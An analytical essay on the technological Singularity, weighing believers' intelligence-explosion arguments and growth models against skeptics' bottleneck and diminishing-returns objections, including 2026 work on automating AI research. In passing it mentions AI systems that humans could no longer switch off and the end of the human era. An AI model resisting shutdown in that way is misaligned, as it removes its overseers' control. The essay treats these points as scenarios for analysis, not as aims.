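# Believers and Skeptics about the Singularity: Judging a Prediction That Cannot Be Tested in Advance

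## What the Singularity claim says and why it cannot be tested in advance

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised period in which technological progress drives further progress, usually through machine intelligence, and becomes radically faster than ever before. The word goes back to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about progress so quick that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Informed people have disagreed about the idea ever since. Believers assign a substantial probability to a Singularity this century, while skeptics consider it very unlikely.

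By August 2026, believers and skeptics disagreed about whether the Singularity had already happened. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had both declared that it had arrived. The scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied that none of the executives making such claims had defined what they meant. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, had already counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and noted that some critics wanted to drop it.

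### Three claims under one name

Most of the confusion comes from three authors. The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

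The first step follows from the definition, but the explosion also requires each improvement to lead to at least one more of similar size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made this requirement explicit in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comparing the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 others, one initial improvement yields about ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the process keeps growing until it meets some physical limit.

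Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, built on Good's mechanism to argue that people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do. A weak chess player likewise cannot predict a strong program's next move. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought such minds could arise in several ways, including computer networks that "wake up", close links between brains and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. But he considered a superhuman mind essential, and thought that without one, fast progress would bring only a glut of technical riches.

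The third claim, made by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technological change has accelerated along a smooth curve since long before computers and will continue to do so. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) defined the Singularity as change so rapid and profound that it amounts to a rupture in human history, though he added that it is a rupture only from the limited viewpoint of people today. Mathematically, growth rates stay finite and the curve has no break. He also rejected Vinge's limit on prediction because he thought humans can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the Singularity.

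These claims lead to different expectations. Kurzweil's claim predicts smooth acceleration now, so any decade of flat progress counts against it. Good's is compatible with decades of slow or erratic progress, followed by an abrupt change once machines do the designing. Vinge's gives very little indication of what anyone would observe afterwards, because it holds that this cannot be foreseen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay argued that the modest versions of the three claims support one another while the strong versions contradict one another. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines and on to 2099 is forecasting what Vinge calls unforeseeable, and is assuming that humans still set the pace of invention when Good would expect machines to set it. Muehlhauser and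 Salamon (2012) showed that an intelligence explosion can be defined without Kurzweil's smooth acceleration, as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

To judge the prediction, it helps to define the Singularity narrowly, as a radical, self-feeding speed-up of technological progress driven by machine intelligence. Believers most often propose an intelligence explosion as the mechanism. This definition leaves open whether Vinge is right that nobody can see past the event. It also separates the claim from Kurzweil's long curve, which could describe the last century correctly even if no such speed-up follows. A machine that outdoes every human at intellectual work would not count as a Singularity if progress then continued at roughly its old pace.

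### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

How radical the speed-up would be depends on the shape of the growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, like money at a fixed rate of interest, though writers on the subject often use the word for any fast growth. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off below a ceiling.

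The three processes in this table all start at 100 and initially grow at 2% a year. The exponential one doubles about every 35 years. The hyperbolic one takes 25 years to double the first time, 12½ the second and 6¼ the third. The S-curve has a ceiling of 500.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 125 | 122 |
| 20 | 149 | 167 | 146 |
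| 30 | 182 | 250 | 173 |
| 40 | 223 | 500 | 202 |
| 49 | 266 | 5,000 | 230 |
| 50 | 272 | no finite value | 233 |
| 100 | 739 | – | 376 |

After ten years the columns differ by less than the error in most economic or technical statistics. By year 49 the hyperbolic value is almost twenty times the exponential one.

A single equation covers two of the columns. Let X be the stock of knowledge or technology, and let its growth per year be gX^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date; the hyperbolic column has φ = 2. Sandberg found that economists who model growth often choose equations that rule out φ greater than 1 because infinite knowledge is impossible. He thought this was too hasty. A formula can describe the coming decades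 well and still fail near its infinite point, where some factor it leaves out becomes dominant.

Few if any believers in the Singularity think that anything physical will become infinite, as Sandberg noted. Their claim requires only that hyperbolic or very fast exponential growth last long enough to transform the world before it levels off. The common objection that nothing physical becomes infinite therefore does not refute their claim.

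### Why the usual check on forecasters fails

Weather forecasts are easier to test than the Singularity claim. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days can later count how many were wet. If about seventy were, the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If only forty were, the forecaster was overconfident about rain and can correct the fault within the season. This method needs many forecasts of the same kind, with results that arrive soon and are hard to dispute.

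A prediction that the Singularity will happen this century can be tested only once. Suppose a mild believer gives it a 10% chance and a skeptic gives it 1%. If the century ends without a Singularity, the believer will have put 90% on that outcome and the skeptic 99%, so the result favours the skeptic by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which is very weak evidence. It would take 32 such centuries in a row, each with its own independent chance, for the record to favour the skeptic by 20 to 1, whereas daily weather forecasts can be tested 32 times in about a month.

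Many people who now argue about the claim will also not live to see the result of its one trial. Often the claim carries no date, so the trial has no end. Vinge cited the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making the same promise for thirty years, and gave a window of 2005 to 2030 so that nobody could accuse him of letting the deadline slide. But even a dated prediction can fail without refuting the argument behind it. In a passage that Vinge reprinted, Good judged it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. No such machine appeared. This counted against Good's timing but not against the mechanism he proposed, because the date did not follow from the mechanism.

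Confirmation, if it came, would probably come too late to be useful. Vinge expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers involved, with the human era over perhaps a month or two later, or even a day or two. Anyone who had waited for proof would have no time to prepare. Other writers suggest that people might not notice the event at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compared it to falling through the edge of a black hole, where everything still looks the same to the person falling. The futurist Jamais Cascio, quoted in John's *The Singularity* (2016), doubted that a Singularity would be visible to those living through it. If they are right, believers and skeptics could still disagree afterward about whether it had happened.

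A prediction about a distant date can be tested early if it also gives numbers for the years before. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years. Their formula gave a number for every year and went to infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), population began to fall behind the curve around 1993, more than thirty years before that date. Good's mechanism gives no numbers for the years before machines do much of the designing, and this lack of numbers, more than the remoteness of the event, prevents ordinary checking.

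### Prior and likelihood ratio

A claim that nobody can check outright can still gain or lose probability. The prior is the probability that a person gives to it before considering the evidence at hand. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence: it is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' theorem, written in odds, joins the two:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

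Suppose a believer gives the Singularity a 30% chance (odds of 3 to 7) and a skeptic gives it 2% (odds of 1 to 49). Suppose also, with invented numbers, that both think the pace of AI progress has a 60% chance of doubling within the next few years if a Singularity is coming, and a 20% chance if none is. If the pace doubles, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so the believer moves to odds of 9 to 7 (56%) and the skeptic to 3 to 49 (about 6%). If it doesn't double, the ratio is 40/80, or one half, and their estimates drop to 18% and 1%.

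So the same fact can move both people in the same direction, by the same factor, and still leave them far apart. Both are responding reasonably, but their disagreement need not survive more evidence. Four independent observations of that strength would raise the skeptic's estimate from 2% to 62%.

Suppose that a new AI model beats last year's on a standard test. If that was 95% likely on either hypothesis, the ratio is one, and nobody should change their probability, however striking the score. A person's probability should already reflect what they expect to happen. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, worries about people who break this rule without noticing. They expect much better systems and give a low probability to disaster, yet they can predict that they will feel more alarmed once the systems arrive.

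No evidence can change a prior of exactly 0% or 100%. According to Gizmodo, Good, a Bayesian, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) distinguishes a "strong" camp, which holds that a radical transformation through AI is inevitable, from a "weak" camp, which thinks it likely and so can still learn from evidence. The paper also argues that the dispute depends more on how people read the history of technology than on technical facts about AI. If so, much of the disagreement comes from people's priors, and better data about this year's models will not remove that part.

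In the example, both people agreed on the 60% and the 20%. In real disputes, each side chooses its own figures, and after the event people easily come to believe they expected what happened. An observation helps to settle the dispute only if the two sides expected it to different degrees, and it helps much more if they record their expectations beforehand.

### What could surprise a believer, or a skeptic

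LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking, reran a post in which Yudkowsky warned against people who act unsurprised by surprising data, perhaps because their model is too vague for any fact to contradict it. In the thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Beware the Unsurprised*, a reader applied the warning to belief in runaway AI. The reader asked whether data could ever surprise someone who holds that belief, or whether the singularity is "always near."

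Another participant gave an honest but incomplete answer, saying that a believer would have to reconsider if a stated year (usually 2100) passed without a Singularity, if someone showed AI to be impossible in principle, or if an AI of human or slightly greater intelligence appeared and did not then improve itself explosively. The questioner was not satisfied, and compared promising a Singularity within a few years of the first smarter-than-human AI to promising that the world will end a few years after astronomers detect an antimatter asteroid on a collision course.

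The comparison is partly fair, because a test that can begin only when smarter-than-human AI exists begins very close to the event. But an AI that stalled would still be evidence against the claim, since a believer should expect a stall less than a skeptic does. Evidence could also appear years earlier, before any AI is fully human-level. If AI systems took over a large and growing share of AI research and the pace of progress hardly changed, that would fit the skeptic's view better than the believer's.

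Vinge did better than most believers because he tried to imagine what we would see if no Singularity were coming. He wrote that the performance curves of computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines. This sign was early, measurable and dated, but seeing it would have been much stronger evidence against a Singularity than not seeing it would have been for one. Say, again with invented numbers, that such a levelling-off had a 30% chance if no Singularity was coming and a 5% chance if one was. Seeing it would have cut the believer's odds to a sixth, while not seeing it would have raised them by only about a third, since plenty of skeptics also expected faster computers. His positive symptoms, such as automation of higher and higher levels of work, are also weak evidence for a Singularity, because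 a skeptic can expect a great deal of automation too.

Skeptics also have difficulty saying what evidence would change their minds. John quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker as seeing "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming Singularity, but the quoted remark includes no observation that would change that verdict. Marcus was more specific in the summer of 2026. The Week reports his list of things that should be different if the Singularity had arrived: employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI would not be quietly hiring people again, an age of abundance would have begun, and humans could no longer switch the systems off. The absence of these changes is reasonable evidence that the Singularity has not happened yet. But they would be poor warnings that it is about to happen, since the last two would appear only once the matter was settled. A skeptic who would be persuaded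 only by a machine that nobody can turn off would also have to wait for the event itself.

Just as believers can keep moving the predicted date, skeptics can protect their view from evidence by calling each new acceleration ordinary progress after it happens. For their view to be testable early, skeptics have to name something that their reason for doubt rules out. Some skeptics argue that a bottleneck, an input nobody can speed up, will limit the whole process. Their argument fairly clearly rules out a large and lasting rise in the pace of AI progress while that input stays scarce, however much of the research machines come to do.

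Believers can say where such a rise should begin. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, and chip production. AI will probably automate the software loop first, and that loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory. If the mechanism works, believers' and skeptics' predictions should therefore differ first on the pace of AI software research, and only later on the output of chip plants.

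## The case for a Singularity: growth that speeds itself up

Believers give two kinds of reasons for expecting a Singularity. The first is a trend in which the growth rates of computing power and world output have themselves risen over time and may keep rising. The second is a mechanism by which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Both extrapolate beyond the data, either by extending the trend itself or by extending the feedback behind it. The case depends more on the mechanism, because the trends alone cannot explain why growth in the richest countries has held steady for 150 years, or what might end that steadiness.

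### Trends that steepen

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns starts from two feedback loops. People use the methods developed at one stage of a technology to build the next, so progress compounds. As the technology becomes cheaper and more useful, people put more money and effort into it, so the rate of compounding rises. Kurzweil concluded that growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.

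Kurzweil's main evidence was a set of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, compared by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepted that each technology eventually reaches its limits, but argued that another then replaces it and computing power per dollar keeps growing. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest. The four past transitions between technologies support his view but do not guarantee a fifth.

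He also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every ten years. If each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, the twenty-first century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) years of progress at the pace of 2000, which is roughly the 20,000 years he announced. The arithmetic is right, but the ten-year doubling is a shaky estimate because technological progress as a whole, unlike instructions per second per dollar, has no agreed unit of measurement.

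World output has a unit and a much longer record. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer studied estimates of human population going back a million years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) recounts his finding that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people alive at the time. A larger population has more ideas, everyone can use a good idea once someone has had it, and better techniques feed more people. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson described the record of economic output as a sequence of exponential growth modes (foraging, farming, industry), each with a far shorter doubling time than the one before.

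Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a single curve to world output instead. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know what past growth implied about the future. His series starts in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, for a total of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. It ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion, twice the figure for 2000. In his model, the growth rate can rise with output, and random shocks represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. He simulated 10,000 histories from 10,000 BCE, and actual output stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. When he ran the model forward from 2019, the median path reached infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

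In the model, the chance that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman acknowledged that this figure does not include the chance that the equation itself is wrong. He took the result as a sign that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could end in either an explosion or a collapse, but he did not expect output to become infinite.

In his own checks, he also found places where the smooth curve fits badly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the paths simulated from earlier data, so the industrial revolution looks like a real break. The last four data points, all since 1990, were low. Hanson's separate modes fit both facts more easily, because they allow long stretches of steady growth between jumps. But then we can't tell from steady growth when another jump will come, or whether one will.

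Believers have an explanation for why growth has recently been steady. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) points to the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grow richer. For most of history, extra output led to more people, who had more ideas. After the transition, extra output mostly raised incomes instead, and this feedback loop broke. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a colleague of Roodman's, argues that if ideas get harder to find, the population must grow just to keep economic growth exponential, so it is unsurprising that growth has not risen since 1880. But the same models allow faster-than-exponential growth if more output once again leads to more "people".

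AI systems could take the place of those people, since a richer economy can build more of them without waiting twenty years for them to grow up. By the colleague's reading of Roodman's curve, there is an even chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, fast enough to double in about 2.6 years. But the long-run trend supports such a forecast only if AI can do what population growth used to do, so believers need an argument that it can.

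### Better designers, better designs

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument as three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. For each premise, he assumed that no disaster, shortage or deliberate decision stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. By "soon" he meant within decades, and the whole sequence could take centuries.

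For the first premise, he argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it faster. He supported the second by noting that engineers can usually improve a method once it works. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents have no obvious way to improve the result, whereas machine learning researchers can refine the learning algorithm or train for longer.

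The third premise rests on Good's chain of machines that design better machines. The chain keeps going only if an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument and perhaps the best one to attack. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain, and so on, all the generations together would add only about 21%.

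Chalmers thought that gains were more likely to grow than shrink. He argued that fairly small differences in design ability among humans produce very large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped originate the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This example is suggestive, but it compares two people facing the same problems. The thesis concerns a succession of machines, each of which must improve on a design after its predecessors have already made the easier improvements.

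Chalmers also argued that the case can rest on weaker assumptions. The thesis has to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations, perhaps a hundred. The growing ability could be skill at programming instead of general intelligence, which some psychologists doubt exists. That would be enough if better programmers can build still better ones and if other abilities people care about, such as skill at science, rise along with programming skill. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He thought that if an intelligence explosion failed to follow, the most likely reason would be that people or machines had chosen not to proceed.

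Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* replaces the thesis with a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how difficult the AI is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Once the AI supplies most of it, optimisation power rises with the AI's ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster still. If recalcitrance rises quickly enough, progress slows even though optimisation power is still increasing.

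In one version of Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites these figures to show how strong the growth assumptions are, and argues that neither Bostrom nor Chalmers supports those assumptions adequately. Bostrom thought the increase would very likely take years at most, and possibly only days or hours.

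The ratio helps sort the considerations, but it is compatible with any outcome until someone specifies how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

### The feedback equation

Economists have a standard way to do this. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given stock of computers can do, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

(dA/dt)/A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

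The left side is the proportional growth rate of A, such as 5% a month, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, the growth rate less than doubles, because researchers duplicate work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, other things equal. In Bostrom's terms, R^λ is optimisation power and A^β is recalcitrance, the difficulty of each further percentage gain.

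Ord traces the equation to a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises, because the factor A^(−β) shrinks. The growth rate stays constant only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times for every doubling of cumulative research effort, and this ratio is r, the returns to research. If r is 2 and research effort doubles every 24 months, efficiency doubles every 12 months.

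Now suppose that AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers. So R is proportional to A, and with a suitable choice of units R = A. Substituting A for R gives

(dA/dt)/A = c · A^λ · A^(−β) = c · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends on A alone. It rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. Growth is exponential if r equals 1 and slows if r is less than 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

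The table shows three cases with λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the previous one | 0.71 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 1st doubling (months) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 14.3 |
| 3rd | 6.0 | 12 | 17.0 |
| 5th | 3.0 | 12 | 24.0 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 12 | 57.1 |
| All ten together | 39.7 | 120 | 295 |

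Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. With r = 2 this takes 40 months, and even an endless series of doublings would take only 12/(1 − 0.71) ≈ 41 months. With r = 0.8 it takes almost 25 years, even though AI does all the research in both cases. So fully automating AI research does not by itself imply a Singularity.

If ideas never got harder to find, β would be 0 and each doubling would take half as long as the last. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this case in 1985, in which AIs do the research that speeds up the chips they run on. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

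Ord gives one reason the formula has to fail before it reaches infinity. Each round of improvement takes time, which he calls the generation time, because someone or something has to design the new system, train it and put it to work. If that time has a minimum, however small, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and A stays finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential for a while.

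Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would start at its steady human pace and accelerate as AI took over the research. Once nobody could shorten the rounds further, it would settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off near some ceiling. He adds that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would still produce a decade of progress every year and bring many of the same dangers.

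### Why believers go beyond the data

AI software has improved quickly in recent years, but at a fairly steady pace, so a skeptic can reasonably ask why anyone should expect it to accelerate. Believers answer that people have done most of the research so far, and that the steady pace doesn't rule out a very different one once AI does most of it.

Suppose that r is 2 and human research effort doubles every 24 months. Efficiency then doubles every 12 months. It also doubles every 12 months if r is 0.8 and research effort doubles every 9.6 months, so the two cases produce the same efficiency curve. But if AI takes over the research while the computing stock stays fixed, the next two doublings take 8.5 and 6 months when r is 2, and 14 and 17 months when r is 0.8.

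Simply extending the efficiency curve would therefore give the wrong forecast in both cases. Believers instead base their forecast on r, which they estimate by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. It is harder to establish whether any period of past growth can confirm the equation itself, but the reasoning is legitimate in principle. Engineers similarly measure a material's properties in small samples and use them to predict how a new structure will behave.

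World history also gives the mechanism some support. Kremer explains past growth with nearly the same equation, with people in place of machines. In his account, better technology raised the population, and the larger population produced more research. If he is right, a similar loop sped up growth for thousands of years. This evidence is indirect, because the exponents for farming and metalwork may differ from those for AI software, and the old loop took centuries to do what the new one is supposed to do in months.

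The argument depends most on the step from R to A, which requires AI to do essentially all of the research. If people still have to do some essential part of it, total effort stops growing in proportion to A, and the human part can limit the pace. The step also requires λ and β to keep roughly their old values while the research workforce grows to an unprecedented size. An r of 1.4 measured among a few thousand human researchers is weak evidence about millions of automated ones if those mostly repeat one another's experiments. Finally, r has to stay above 1 for several doublings in a row, because a single fast doubling would benefit AI companies but would not be a break in history.

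The equation may also model the wrong kind of growth. Ord points out that when A stands for efficiency, the model describes an explosion of labour, with ever more copies of equally able workers but no growth in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the systems could also make themselves smarter and presumably would whenever that worked better. This helps the believer if the copies are useful researchers to begin with. If the hard problems need one exceptional researcher and the copies are all mediocre, adding more may achieve very little.

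### The case as of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the argument. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with economists, philosophers and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less, and they focus on the software loop because it has the shortest delays.

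Engineers have long used computers to design better ones, and this has not caused runaway growth. Chan and colleagues reply that people still did most of that work. As AI systems take over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the process that produces the next one. They report that AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build AI systems, and that some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long research projects at around mid-2028.

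To show how large an automated workforce might be, they start from OpenAI's computing power, which they estimate could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They equate one researcher's working day with about 500,000 tokens, the amount models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million automated researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies now employ.

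The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems, and it counts all the computing power OpenAI could use to run its models, including what it now uses to serve customers. The number of workers also overstates the gain in research, since the authors expect many of the additional researchers to duplicate one another's work. Even if the number is a hundred times too high, the workforce would still be far larger than it is today.

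They then calculate how fast progress would accelerate under full automation. Averaging published estimates for three fields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the previous one. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates for training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

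The threshold depends on the ratio of λ to β, but the speed depends on the difference between them, and the calculation probably overstates the speed. It uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the growth rate. In Jones's model, as Ord presents it, λ is at most 1, because additional researchers get in one another's way. If r stays the same and λ is capped at 1, β is about 0.72 and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still extremely fast, so the cap does little to weaken the believer's case. An r below 1 would matter much more, and in two of the three fields the range of uncertainty extends below 1.

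Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and several other weaknesses. The estimates of r come from years in which computing power was growing rapidly along with research effort, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra computers. If so, r would be lower once the computing stock stopped growing. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting them could raise r. Economists have mostly checked this kind of equation against growth of a few percent a year, much slower than the growth the argument applies it to. And r must eventually drop below 1, because software cannot improve without limit on a fixed stock of hardware.

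The most serious doubt concerns computing power for experiments, which the equation leaves out. Researchers test new ideas by training models, often small ones, and then have to judge whether the results will hold at full scale. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. If small experiments remain informative, the constraint is much weaker. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and the authors hope further research would improve these methods, but they say nobody yet knows which case is true.

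They have even less evidence about time. A leading model can take three months or more to train, and adding researchers does not by itself shorten that. Companies could improve one model repeatedly instead of training new ones from scratch, or find ways to train with less computation, but it is unclear how far either method can go. Data could be another constraint, though perhaps a weaker one in AI research than in biology, because an AI system can change a program, run it and quickly see whether the change helped. The authors cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome the limits set by tasks that resist automation, but admit that they have no measurements of which tasks those will be.

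They conclude only that a coherent path to a software-driven explosion exists and that the present evidence is consistent with it. They judge that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would speed up even with no growth in human staff or computing power. They think newer systems are probably getting close. AI companies are still adding computing power, so faster progress alone would not show that the acceleration had become self-sustaining.

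## The case against: bottlenecks and diminishing returns

A skeptic can accept that AI will help improve AI and still expect no Singularity. One reason is diminishing returns. Each advance may take more research than the last, until even a huge automated workforce makes slow progress. Another reason is bottlenecks. Some necessary part of the work may stay slow however fast the rest becomes. Early versions of the skeptics' case relied on a claim about the human brain.

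### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT's *Technology Review*. They were responding to Kurzweil's prediction that the Singularity would arrive around 2045. They thought it might happen, but not for a very long time. They argued that it would require smarter software as well as faster hardware, and they believed that writing such software required a scientific understanding of human cognition.

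AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into steps. Programmers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Copying a brain requires both a good scan and knowledge of how the scanned parts behave. Building from scratch looked far off in 2011, and AI research did not seem to be accelerating. Progress on any of these routes would have to speed up enormously to meet Kurzweil's date.

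Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake" to prevent this. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Extracts in *Existential risk from AI* add that breakthroughs arrive irregularly and sometimes overturn ideas that scientists thought were settled. Their extreme case was the brain, and Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their contrast between a computer, with its billions of identical transistors, and a brain, in which evolution has shaped every structure for a particular task.

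Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long passages of his reply. He argued that the brain cannot contain so much unique detail, because a separate design for every circuit would take hundreds of trillions of bytes and the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information. He concluded that the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must come largely from repeated patterns. This is a good argument against the claim that every structure is unique, but it limits only the length of the instructions for building a brain. Short instructions can still be very hard to discover or understand, and Kurzweil granted that the path from genome to brain is not straightforward.

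Allen and Greaves had also said that Kurzweil's laws would "work until they don't". Kurzweil answered that they had confused one technology, such as the vacuum tube, with the larger trend. He compared the trend to the behaviour of a gas, which physicists can predict precisely although each molecule moves at random. The comparison is weak, because the behaviour of a gas is an average over a huge number of molecules, whereas Kurzweil's trend in the twentieth century was made up of only five technologies.

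Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied more simply that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Cannon had brain scanning in mind, but the general point has held up well. AI companies have since trained systems that write most of the companies' own code, without scanning a brain or having the theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. The brake Allen and Greaves described may well slow neuroscience, but AI researchers used a different approach.

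The argument also lacked numbers. As AI Impacts points out, slow progress toward a distant goal does not show that researchers will miss a particular date unless someone measures both the speed and the distance. Economists have made such measurements in other fields, and later skeptics rely on them.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are warier and live deeper. Research productivity, the progress that a given amount of research produces, falls as the easy discoveries run out.

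His main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that between 1971 and 2014 the semiconductor industry kept up Moore's law only by expanding its research enormously. Research productivity halved roughly every ten years, so the same percentage improvement in chips took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Drug research has fared worse by the measure Thorstad cites. A billion dollars of spending, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

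AI systems doing research would also face declining research productivity. They might cope better than people with a growing stock of knowledge, which would remove one cause of the decline, but the easier discoveries would still have been made already. Thorstad adds that even a mild decline becomes severe when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

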